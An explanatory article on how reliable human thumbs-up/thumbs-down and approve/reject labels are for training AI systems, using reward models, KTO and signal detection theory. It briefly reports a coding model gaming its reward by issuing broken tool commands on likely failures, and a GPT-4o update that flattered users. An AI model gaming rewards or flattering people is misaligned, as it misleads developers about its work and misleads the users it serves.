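# How reliable are human approve-or-reject signals for training AI systems?

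## Approve and reject labels and how they train a model

A large language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then train it further to make its answers more helpful, accurate and safe. Much of this later training relies on human judgement, because nobody can write a formula that scores an essay or a conversation. Developers collect people's opinions of the model's outputs and adjust the model toward the outputs people favour. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

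An approval signal is a person's yes-or-no verdict on a single output or action of an AI system. Developers use, or could use, these verdicts to train the system. The reviewer is the person who gives the verdict, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user.

The most familiar approve-or-reject label is the thumbs up or thumbs down under a chatbot's answer. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, counts this among the most common ways to collect feedback on models in public use. Users get no criteria for rating an answer and don't have to rate it. Paid annotators, by contrast, answer a stated question. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle personal information, annotators marked whether each response leaked something sensitive and whether it left out something the task needed.

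A newer approve-or-reject signal is a user's decision on an AI agent's plan. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can have the agent study a task and propose changes before it edits any file. The user can then approve the plan and let the agent proceed with few interruptions, approve it but review each edit by hand, or choose "No, keep planning" and explain what to change. xAI's *Plan Mode* has a similar approval step. These options are meant to steer the session, so a developer who wanted to train on users' choices would have to decide what each one means. A user may choose "no" to reject a bad plan or to refine a decent one, and a user who chooses "yes" is also deciding how closely to watch the work that follows.

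Training by button press is older than language models. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had people watch a program play Tetris and reward or punish its moves. The program fitted a model of the trainer's reactions and chose the move it predicted the trainer would like best. By the third game it cleared about 66 lines. The best of the self-taught programs it was compared with cleared about 5 at that stage, though some of the others reached thousands of lines after 1,500 games or more.

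### One output or two

For most language model feedback, the reviewer instead sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) uses the term "binary preference" for this choice, which can mislead because the reviewer doesn't approve or reject either answer.

A pairwise comparison only ranks two answers. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, and both may be wrong. An approve-or-reject label records whether a single output passed or failed, but not by how much.

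The Bradley-Terry model, the usual model of paired choices, gives each answer a score r. The probability that a reviewer prefers A to B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Adding five points to both scores doesn't change this probability, so paired data cannot show the score at which an answer becomes acceptable. For the same reason, a reviewer's generosity cancels out if it applies equally to both answers, whereas in a single verdict it biases the label toward approval.

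Comparing answers in pairs also has drawbacks. When two answers are about equally good, annotators still have to pick one, which *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, identifies as a source of noise. Pairs are also awkward to collect outside the laboratory. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) note that a product must interrupt its users to get a comparison, whereas clicks and likes on a single response come from normal use. Whether people judge more accurately in pairs is a separate empirical question.

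### From a verdict to a reward

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a contract, reads the answer and presses thumbs down. The developer stores the prompt, the answer and a label y, which is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. Many such records train a reward model, a second model whose job is to predict approval. It reads the prompt and the answer and produces a score s, and p = σ(s) is then its predicted probability that a reviewer would approve. Training reduces the logistic loss, also known as binary cross-entropy:

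L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Suppose the reward model gave the summary a score of 0.4, which makes p about 0.60. The user rejected the summary, so y = 0 and the loss is −log 0.40, or about 0.91. If the user had approved it, the loss would have been about 0.51. The slope of the loss with respect to the score is p − y. Here the slope is +0.60, so training pushes the score down. With an approval, the slope would have been −0.40, and training would have pushed the score up somewhat less strongly.

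Over many records, these pushes balance out. If reviewers approve 70 of 100 answers that the reward model cannot tell apart, the balance is at p = 0.70, a score of about 0.85. The formula does not include whether the summaries were accurate. Pan and colleagues make this explicit by treating the true preference and the observed feedback as separate variables, and ordinary training has access only to the observed feedback.

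The reward model then takes the place of the reviewers in training. The AI system writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this method at Meta with "Love Reactions", hearts that users can attach to chatbot messages. They labelled each message 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if not, and trained a reward model on a million examples. They then used its score, along with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train a larger model. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the heaviest weight on predicted hearts received 28% more hearts than the baseline, and a version with a third of that weight received 9.7% more. The most visible change was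 a more positive, "bubbly" tone.

Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so the team raised the share to 10% in the training data. This multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111 and adds roughly 4.7 to every score the reward model learns. The ranking of answers stays the same, but the predicted probability p no longer estimates how often real users give a heart.

The other choice is how to treat silence. A missing heart counts as a 0, although many users presumably liked an answer and did nothing. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, instead had their program learn nothing from a silent trainer, who might have looked away or been content. Skipping cases is also risky. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the software company Cursor at first discarded examples in which its coding model,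 Composer, gave one of its tools an invalid command. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, since those attempts never earned a negative reward. The team fixed this by counting those attempts as failures.

### Training without pairs or a reward model

Developers can also train the AI system directly on the verdicts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this with comparisons between pairs of responses. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which uses verdicts on single responses. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly.

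KTO compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy from before this stage, π₀. For each labelled output it computes

r = log [π(output | prompt) / π₀(output | prompt)]

A positive r means that the model has become more likely to produce this output than it used to be. The reference point z₀ is the average of the same quantity over the outputs the model would now produce, a measure of how far the model as a whole has moved. The value of an example is then

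- λ₊ σ(β(r − z₀)) if the reviewer approved the output,
- λ₋ σ(β(z₀ − r)) if the reviewer rejected it.

Training maximizes the average value. The constant β sets how soon the value levels off, and the weights λ₊ and λ₋ set how much approvals and rejections count.

If the model raises the probability of an approved output in a crude way that also shifts everything else, the reference point z₀ rises along with r and the value hardly improves. To improve the value, the model has to learn what distinguishes approved outputs from the rest. Computing z₀ exactly would be slow, so the method estimates it by pairing prompts with outputs that belong to other prompts in the same batch.

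The weights can compensate for unequal numbers of approvals and rejections. With one approval for every ten rejections, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a λ₊ of 10 to 15 and a λ₋ of 1. They chose this range because it performed well on benchmarks, and they note that a task such as preventing toxic text may need more weight on rejections.

KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, one model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. With only one output per prompt, which halved the data, the model still scored 50.0% after KTO.

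These results are strong evidence about the algorithm but rather weak evidence about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the experimenters made their yes-or-no labels by splitting existing pairs. They labelled the preferred answer "desirable" and the other "undesirable", an assumption they call naive. No reviewer in those datasets had to decide whether an answer was good enough on its own. The method has spread nonetheless. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), for instance, applies it to models that refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it word by word.

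### What current systems use

Most large-scale pipelines still rely mainly on pairs, according to the 2026 survey, and Lambert describes training on rankings as common practice. The split between human and AI feedback behind the newest models is not public.

Single verdicts mostly supplement other training signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the company's existing signals. Meta's experiment also kept paired comparisons for its helpfulness reward.

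Coding tools rely more heavily on user verdicts. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts with the Tab key or ignores. Cursor turns these verdicts directly into rewards, without a reward model. In the paper's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so making a suggestion is better than showing nothing only when p exceeds 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor also converts users' responses into rewards for Composer, and can release a retrained model as often as every five hours.

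On April 24, 2026, GitHub began training AI models on interaction data from individual Copilot subscribers who have not opted out. The data include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and the outputs that users accepted or modified.

Researchers have found more sources of yes-or-no labels. *RLBFF* (2025), from NVIDIA, extracts specific questions from written comments, such as whether the code is readable, and trains reward models on the yes-or-no answers. *WildReward* (2026) infers a user's satisfaction from their next message in the conversation, so the user never knowingly gives a verdict.

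### Reliability, agreement and validity

All these methods take the label as given. How much we can trust it depends on three properties that people easily confuse. Reliability means that the same reviewer gives an item the same verdict when reviewing it again. Agreement means that different reviewers give the item the same verdict. Validity means that the verdict correctly reflects whether the output meets the task's standard.

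Suppose two reviewers are given ten answers with references and should reject any that cites a nonexistent source. Answers 3, 6 and 9 each cite one. The reviewers instead judge the answers by how well they read, and both dislike answer 5, which is accurate but clumsy.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the standard | good | good | defective | good | good | defective | good | good | defective | good |
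| Reviewer A | approve | approve | approve | approve | reject | approve | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| Reviewer B | approve | approve | approve | approve | reject | approve | approve | approve | approve | approve |

They agree on all ten answers, and if both repeat their verdicts a week later, their reliability is perfect too. But they approved all three defective answers and rejected a good one, so only six of their ten verdicts were correct. Someone who approved everything unread would have got seven right. It is impossible to tell from the table whether they couldn't recognize a false reference or noticed something odd and approved the answer anyway. In signal detection theory, the first is a problem of sensitivity and the second a problem of criterion.

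Disagreement between annotators tells us more about their error rate than agreement does. When two people give opposite yes-or-no verdicts on an item that has a right answer, exactly one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. *SoliReward* cites agreement of about 89% for yes-or-no checklists in earlier work on generated images and video. If that means two annotators matched on 89% of items, their average error rate was at least 5.5%. The figure sets almost no upper limit, because both could in principle have been wrong on every item they agreed on.

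Careful labelling projects use disagreement between annotators to find mistakes. One example is *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that judge the work of computer-operating AI agents. Three annotators independently judged each recorded agent run that passed an initial filter and wrote out their reasons. Disagreements went to more experienced reviewers. The work took roughly 800 hours. This process is good at catching one annotator's mistake, but when all three make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to send to a reviewer.

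Reliability has its own difficulties. Knox and Stone already treated human reward as a moving target, since trainers expect more as the program improves.

The validity of approve-or-reject labels is hardest to check when there is no answer key. Before OpenAI released its April 2025 update, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' feedback and released the update. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company thinks thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably contributed to this behaviour, but it released several changes together and did not isolate their effects.

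Han and colleagues would object that annotators are no more reliable than users, because people who follow a developer's guidelines may not want what users want. They also checked their signal against later behaviour. A ten-point rise in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs up. The link is real but correlational, and people can return to a chatbot that misleads them. Hearts may be a reasonable measure of whether a user was pleased, but users seldom send one after a refusal, which makes hearts a poor measure of whether the model was right to refuse. The same reward model therefore gave lower scores to justified refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, and the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

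## Signal detection theory: separating skill from leniency

The two reviewers in the last example may have lacked the skill to spot false references, or they may have been lenient. Radiologists faced the same question in 1949, when Garland, the president of the Radiological Society of North America, reported that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) recounts that this disturbed the profession until researchers traced part of the disagreement to response bias, meaning that some radiologists wanted more evidence than others before they called an image abnormal.

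Signal detection theory separates the two explanations. It took its modern form in the early 1950s, in work on electronic signals, and psychologists adopted it almost at once. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) traces the central idea to 1860, when Gustav Fechner proposed that the felt heaviness of a weight varies from one lift to the next because of noise in the nervous system. Someone who calls the lighter of two weights heavier is therefore reporting what they felt on that occasion, not guessing.

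### Two curves and a line

Suppose a reviewer reads an AI system's summary of a contract and comes away with some degree of suspicion that something is wrong. This suspicion is the evidence, x. It is private, and it is noisy because an accurate summary with an odd turn of phrase can raise suspicion, while a summary with an invented clause may read smoothly. Over many accurate summaries, the values of x form a bell curve. Over many defective ones, they form a second bell curve centered on a higher value. The two curves overlap, and the reviewer has to choose a cutoff and reject any summary whose x falls above it.

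*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) uses the example of glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to raise the pressure in the eye. In its simplified version, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at readings of 30 or above will miss some diseased eyes and misdiagnose some healthy ones. Lowering that threshold reduces the first error but increases the second. Both errors can be reduced only if a better test or a better judge makes the two ranges overlap less.

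Each verdict on an AI output has one of four outcomes:

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Output is defective | hit | miss (mistaken approval) |
| Output is good | false rejection | correct approval |

The hit rate H is the share of defective outputs above the line, and the false rejection rate F is the share of good outputs above it. The shares of defective and good outputs that the reviewer approves are therefore 1 − H and 1 − F. Swets and colleagues call a low line "lenient" because it makes a positive finding easy. When the positive finding is a rejection, however, a reviewer with a low line is harsh and one with a high line is lenient.

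To measure skill and leniency separately, we have to convert H and F into positions on the evidence scale, using the function z. z(q) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share q of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, z(0.16) is about −1 and z(0.023) is about −2.

Now put the middle of the good curve at 0, use its standard deviation as the unit, and suppose that the defective curve is equally wide. The distance between their middles is the sensitivity, d′. If the line is at k, a share F of the good curve lies above it, which makes k = −z(F). A share H of the defective curve lies above it, which makes d′ − k = z(H). Adding the two equations gives

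d′ = z(H) − z(F).

The criterion c is the distance from the midpoint between the curves to the line. That is k − d′/2, or

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

A reviewer with a d′ of 0 cannot tell good outputs from defective ones. A reviewer with a c of 0 leans neither way, and one with a positive c leans toward approval. Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, so that a positive c means the reviewer leans toward rejection.

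### Two reviewers with the same skill

Reviewer 1 rejects 84% of defective outputs and 16% of good ones. Reviewer 2 rejects 50% of defective outputs and 2.3% of good ones. For reviewer 1, d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2 and c is 0. For reviewer 2, d′ is 0 − (−2) = 2 and c is −½(0 − 2) = 1. The two reviewers are equally good at telling defective outputs from good ones, but reviewer 2 wants one standard deviation more evidence before rejecting.

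| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity d′ | 2 | 2 |
| Criterion c | 0 | 1 |
| Correct verdicts, half of outputs defective | 84% | 74% |
| Correct verdicts, 5% of outputs defective | 84% | 95% |
| Approval rate, half of outputs defective | 50% | 74% |
| Approval rate, 5% of outputs defective | 81% | 95% |

A manager who judged reviewers by accuracy would prefer reviewer 1 in the first case and reviewer 2 in the second, although neither reviewer has changed. If 5% of outputs are defective, 1,000 outputs contain 50 defects. Reviewer 1 approves 8 of them and wrongly rejects 152 good outputs. Reviewer 2 approves 25 defects and wrongly rejects 22 good outputs. Reviewer 2's accuracy is therefore about 95%, which a person could also reach by approving everything without reading it.

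The approval rate is no better as a measure of skill. When half the outputs are defective, reviewer 1 approves 50% of all outputs, and so, on average, does someone who flips a coin for each.

Wixted gives the mirror image of this example. In his memory test, one participant scores 84% and another, who leans toward calling faces familiar, scores 74%, yet both have a d′ of 2. He argues that percent correct isn't a neutral measure because it too rests on a theory, usually that people either recognize an item or don't. Subtracting F from H, another common shortcut, also gives different scores to reviewers with the same d′, 0.68 for reviewer 1 and 0.48 for reviewer 2.

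Measuring d′ requires both good and defective items. As Wixted notes, a participant who answers "yes" to each of 25 familiar faces gets all of them right, whether their memory is excellent or they have none. Likewise, a developer who tests reviewers only on known defects can't distinguish a skilled reviewer from one who rejects everything.

Separating skill from leniency also requires enough items. Because z is infinite when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, analysts usually replace 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of items. A reviewer who rejects none of 20 good outputs would then get a false-alarm rate (F) of 0.025. This correction makes z finite but adds no information. If 5% of outputs are defective, a random check of 100 contains about five defects, far too few to estimate a hit rate.

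### Where the line should go

Reviewer 2's leniency may not be a fault, because the best criterion depends on the prevalence p and on how harmful each kind of error is. In *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) calculate a criterion's value by multiplying the probability of each of the four outcomes by its payoff and adding the results. The best criterion has the highest value.

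We can find it by considering a single output with evidence x. Let D(x) and G(x) be the heights of the defective and good curves at that point. Let C_A be the cost of a mistaken approval and C_R the cost of a mistaken rejection, each compared with the correct verdict. The expected cost of approving is then proportional to p·D(x)·C_A, and that of rejecting to (1 − p)·G(x)·C_R. Rejecting is cheaper when

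D(x)/G(x) > [(1 − p)/p] × [C_R/C_A].

The left side is the likelihood ratio. It compares how often defective and good outputs produce this much evidence. The right side is the optimal cut-off for that ratio, the optimal β. For two bell curves of equal width, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio works out at d′(x − d′/2). At the reviewer's line, x − d′/2 is c, so

ln β = c·d′.

The best criterion c is therefore the natural log of the optimal β divided by d′. When half the outputs are defective and both kinds of error are equally bad, the optimal β is 1 and the best c is 0, which is reviewer 1's criterion. If only 5% are defective and the errors are still equally bad, the optimal β is 0.95/0.05 = 19, and for a d′ of 2 the best c is about 1.47. A reviewer who used this criterion would be right 96% of the time but miss 68% of the defects.

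Lower skill makes the result more extreme. At the same prevalence and costs, a reviewer with a d′ of 1 does best at a c of 2.94, where they reject fewer than 1% of defects. This reviewer is most accurate when approving nearly everything, but the verdicts are then almost useless for finding defects.

The best line also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a mistaken approval is about 2.6 times as bad as a mistaken rejection, reviewer 2's line is best. If it is 19 times as bad, the optimal β returns to 1 and reviewer 1's line is best again. The stakes and the numbers also nearly balance in a medical screening example from the National Academies, where 10% of people have the disease, a false positive loses 0.05 years of life and finding the disease gains 0.5. The optimal β is (0.9 × 0.05)/(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.90, because the tenfold difference in stakes slightly outweighs the ninefold difference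 in numbers.

The best criterion under the formula depends on how bad each kind of error is, and people may disagree about that. A developer who worries about unsafe answers may see a harmful bias in a criterion that seems sensible to a user who wants to get on with a task.

People also don't reliably set the best criterion, even when the consequences of errors are clear. *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* (Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024) summarizes earlier experiments in which people shifted their criterion too little when one response earned a larger reward than the other. Their shifts were closer to optimal when the prevalence changed, but often still too small.

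### The ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots H against F as the line moves along the evidence scale and the reviewer's skill stays fixed. As the line moves from very high to very low, the point on the curve moves from near the lower left corner, where the reviewer rejects almost nothing, to near the upper right corner, where the reviewer rejects almost everything. Both of our reviewers are on the curve for a d′ of 2, reviewer 1 at F = 0.16 and H = 0.84, and reviewer 2 at F = 0.023 and H = 0.50. More skilled reviewers have a higher curve, and someone who flips a coin is on the diagonal, where H equals F.

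A reviewer's β is the slope of the curve at that reviewer's point. It is 1 for reviewer 1 and about 7.4 for reviewer 2. Swets and colleagues put the slopes found in practice between about 1/5 and 5, so reviewer 2 is rather extreme, and the slope of 19 calculated above is even more extreme.

The curve also shows whether two judges differ in skill or only in where they draw the line. Swets and colleagues describe two thresholds for reading mammograms. At one, the radiologist detects 80% of cancers and flags 20% of women without cancer. At the other, the figures are 95% and 50%. The d′ values are 1.68 and 1.64, so both points lie almost on the same curve. The choice between the thresholds depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how common cancer is among the women screened.

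The area under the curve, A, measures skill across all possible lines and runs from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect discrimination. It is the probability that a reviewer shown one defective and one good output side by side correctly picks out the defective one. If the bell curves are equally wide, A = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z and turns a position back into a share. A d′ of 2 gives an A of 0.92.

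The theory thus predicts that a reviewer who can judge at most 84% of single outputs correctly, when half are defective, will choose correctly in 92% of pairs. The improvement comes from having two pieces of evidence to compare and no approval threshold to set, not from sharper perception. The prediction applies only to pairs with one good and one defective output.

### How well the assumptions hold

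The formulas for d′ and c depend on the two curves being equally wide. This is doubtful for AI outputs, since some defects are glaring and others subtle. Suppose the defective curve is centered at 2 but is 1.5 times as wide as the good curve. The formula then gives a d′ of 1.33 with the line at 0, 1.67 with the line at 1, and 2.00 with the line at 2. The reviewer is equally skilled in all three cases but appears more skilled when more lenient.

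Unequal widths are common. Swets (1986), in *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, collected ROC curves from psychology experiments and practical diagnosis. Plotted as z(H) against z(F), they fitted straight lines well, as expected from bell curves, but their slopes varied. Two equally wide bell curves would always give a slope of 1. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes-or-no verdicts alone can't reveal unequal widths, because they give only one point on the curve. If reviewers also rate how sure they are, each boundary between rating levels gives a point, so six levels give five points. Without such ratings, a modest difference in d′ between a harsh reviewer and a lenient one is weak evidence of a difference in skill.

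Bell curves describe some checks poorly. Suppose a reviewer looks up 60% of the references, rejects every false one among them and trusts the rest. H is 0.60, F is 0, and every miss is a reference the reviewer never looked up. Threshold theories, the main rivals of signal detection theory, treat evidence as all or nothing in this way. Wixted counters that people can report degrees of confidence, which suggests that the evidence behind their decisions is continuous. This is persuasive for judging whether a summary is faithful or an argument sound, but less so for checking a fact that the reviewer either looked up or didn't.

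The calculation also requires the line to stay in place. In *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*, de la Cuesta-Ferrer, Koß and colleagues (2025) found that rats and pigeons moved their lines as the rewards changed, and they warn that unnoticed movement biases both d′ and c. If the line varies at random with a standard deviation half that of the evidence, a true d′ of 2 is measured as about 1.8. Switching between tasks can also move people's standards. In *A robust confidence–accuracy dissociation via criterion attraction*, Rahnev (2021) had 26 people alternate between two tasks. Their confidence standards for the two tasks moved toward each other, even though they had been told that the best strategy was to keep them separate.

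Conversely, c can change while the line stays where it is, because c is measured from the midpoint between the curves, which can move. *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making* (Lee, Denison and Ma, 2023) uses this distinction to reinterpret an experiment on attention. People had a lower c for things they weren't attending to. Earlier researchers had explained this with a single fixed line, but Lee and colleagues show that a moving line could produce the same result.

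The distinction matters for AI systems that improve during training. Suppose the remaining defects become subtler and d′ falls from 2 to 1, while reviewer 1 keeps rejecting at the same level of suspicion. F stays at 16% and H falls from 84% to 50%. As a result, c rises from 0 to 0.5, which makes the reviewer look more lenient even though their threshold for rejecting has not changed.

### When there is no right answer

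Calculating H and F requires knowing which outputs are defective, and even a slightly wrong answer key greatly distorts the estimates when defects are rare. Suppose a reviewer who makes no mistakes checks 1,000 outputs, 50 of them defective, and the key is wrong for 10% of the good outputs and 10% of the defective ones. The key lists 140 outputs as defective, but only 45 of them are. Of those 140, the reviewer rejects only the 45, for an apparent hit rate of 32%. The apparent d′ is about 2.1 and c about 1.5, so a perfect reviewer looks no more skilled than reviewer 2 and even more lenient.

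Many approval signals can't be checked against an answer key. A user who sends a heart to a cheerful answer can't be wrong about having liked it. If a good answer is defined as one the user approves of, no approval can be mistaken, and it makes no sense to ask whether the user was too lenient.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) places labelling tasks on a scale from objective to subjective. Counting how often a name occurs in a document has one right answer. Guidelines can define image classification well, though some images remain ambiguous. Identifying sexist or political language draws on annotators' experiences and beliefs. Kraus and Kroll argue that no single label is correct for the most subjective tasks, and that developers should preserve disagreement instead of treating it all as error. If they are right, d′ and c have no meaning for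 such tasks until someone chooses which labels to count as correct.

Experts can supply the answer key. The theory then measures how well a reviewer separates what the experts would reject from what they would accept. This claim is narrower than measuring quality, but it can be tested if the reviewer's own verdicts don't help make the key. Swets and colleagues give a similar warning about medicine. If doctors use a scan to help settle the true diagnosis, they can't then use that diagnosis to test the scan. Experts may also share preferences that users don't have.

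Written rules make a standard easier to apply consistently, but they can distort it. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes into categories of violence and worked hard to get their coders to agree. The coders did agree, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Kraus and Kroll prefer to ask a sample of the people who will use the system. They compared two filters meant to keep controversial questions away from a company's chatbot. The filters disagreed on about 1,000 of 7,795 questions. They took 50 that only the stricter filter had flagged and asked 80 people whether each called for an opinion or a value judgement. The ratings leaned toward yes for most of the questions, so Kraus and Kroll chose the stricter filter. But agreement among the raters was only 0.21, on a scale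 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An average of such ratings may be good enough for choosing a filter, but using it as an answer key for individual reviewers would mean counting many reasonable verdicts as mistakes.

Sometimes a later outcome shows whether a verdict was right. A student graduates or drops out, and a patient stays free of symptoms for years or doesn't. But outcomes are seldom available for both verdicts. In medicine, surgeons mostly take tissue from patients whose tests were positive. With AI systems, outcomes tend to be available only for approvals, because users run the code they accept and throw away the code they reject. A developer can count the mistaken approvals that come to light, but must also test a sample of the rejected code to calculate H or F.

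The safest option is to test reviewers only on defects that someone can check, such as an invented reference, a failed software test or a leaked phone number. Approving one of these is a mistake regardless of the reviewer's taste. The results may not extend to other defects, however, because a reviewer who is good at spotting false references may not be good at spotting bad advice. Flattery, the fault in OpenAI's April 2025 update, is harder to classify. The person who receives a flattering answer may sincerely like it, in which case a thumbs up accurately reports their preference but is still a mistaken approval under a rule against flattery.

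## What makes reviewers lean toward approving

A reviewer who suspects a defect still has to decide whether to reject the output, and factors unrelated to the output can affect that decision. Some of these factors should shift only the reviewer's criterion. Others also lower sensitivity, because they make reviewers look less closely.

### When rejecting takes more work

Many interfaces make approving easier than rejecting. Approving takes one click, while rejecting may open a box for explaining what was wrong. In the formula for the best criterion, an effort e spent on every rejection raises C_R to C_R + e and lowers C_A to C_A − e. If C_R and C_A are both 1, half the outputs are defective and e is 0.2, the optimal β rises from 1 to 1.2/0.8 = 1.5, and the best c for a d′ of 2 rises from 0 to 0.2. If e is larger than the harm a mistaken approval does to the reviewer personally, the reviewer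 does best never to reject. A paid annotator, who doesn't have to rely on the answer, could easily be in this position.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how the effort of correcting errors affected 2,784 online workers. Each worker checked ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports, though the researchers had prepared the figures and planted the errors. One group only marked each figure as correct or incorrect. The other group also had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure incorrect. The second group rejected fewer of both the wrong and the right figures, as one would expect if the extra work raised their threshold for rejecting. The effect was small. Accuracy was 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for the workers' characteristics.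 The extra work may even have prevented some mistakes, since a worker who searches for the right value sometimes discovers that the original was right.

Effort has a different effect when both approving and rejecting require it. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, gave students in a data science course eight AI suggestions for revising a short proposal. Four were sound and four had deliberate flaws, such as a made-up theory with fictitious references. Of the 129 students in the main comparison, 65 only accepted or rejected each suggestion, and 64 also had to write a reason for every decision. The first group accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions, and the second accepted 41%. The groups accepted 81% and 86% of the sound suggestions, which was not a significant difference.

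H therefore rose from 35% to 59%, and F fell from 19% to 14%. d′ was about 0.5 without reasons and 1.3 with them, while c fell only from 0.6 to 0.4. These values are approximate because they pool all the students in a group, but most of the improvement was clearly in sensitivity. Part of it came from fewer students accepting every suggestion (31% without reasons, 16% with them). Excluding those students, the two groups accepted 49% and 30% of flawed suggestions, so the more selective students differed too.

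It is less clear why writing reasons helped. Many of the reasons were shallow ("it's reasonable"), and some students wrote "Not really necessary" about every flawed suggestion. Perhaps the requirement mainly slowed people down. Compared with the greenhouse gas experiment, this result suggests that reviewers become lenient when only rejecting takes extra effort, and careful when both choices do. But the tasks and the people also differed, and neither experiment compared the two requirements directly.

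### Buttons, defaults and wording

Tao and colleagues gave a third group of students an "accept all" option, like the one in many commercial writing tools. Of these 62 students, 32% used it, almost the same share as accepted all eight suggestions when reviewing them one at a time, so the option seems to have done little to increase blanket acceptance. The comparison is rough because a setup error prevented students who chose "accept some" from selecting more than one suggestion, and only their first choice is usable. Students who accepted everything one at a time took a median of 53 seconds, compared with two minutes for the others in their group.

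People also differ widely in how often they approve mistakes when approving is easy. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), experts labelling medical text could accept a suggested label with a single click. Most accepted between 10% and 20% of the wrong labels, but one accepted 8% and another 58%. These figures cover only wrong labels, so we can't tell from them whether the expert who accepted 58% was lenient or unable to recognize the errors.

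Making approval the default has a stronger effect than making the approve button easy to press, because the default records an approval even when the reviewer does nothing. Suppose reviewer 1 from the earlier example, who rejects 84% of defective outputs and 16% of good ones, stops reading 30% of the outputs and the default approves them. H falls to 59% and F to 11%. The measured d′ drops from 2 to 1.4 and c rises from 0 to 0.5, although the reviewer judges the outputs they do read as before.

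The wording of the question may also matter. Survey researchers use the term acquiescence for a tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. Acquiescence should move the criterion toward approval when the question is "Is this correct?", which Beck and colleagues asked their workers, and toward rejection when it is "Does this contain an error?" A developer can check for acquiescence by randomly assigning half of the reviewers to each question and comparing the two groups' approval rates for the same outputs.

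### Praise for robots and programs

People who train machines by reward and punishment tend to reward more than they punish. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had 18 people teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. The trainers sent feedback messages from −1 to 1, and on average 69.8% of a trainer's messages were positive. Most trainers already favoured positive messages in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly.

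Thomaz and colleagues offered two explanations for the surplus of approvals. Trainers may have wanted to encourage the robot, Sophie, and several said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. A trainer who rewards a bad move as encouragement has loosened their criterion for approval. Trainers may instead have given up on negative feedback because Sophie didn't visibly react to it. In that case, the surplus comes from missing rejections, and the approvals may all be sincere.

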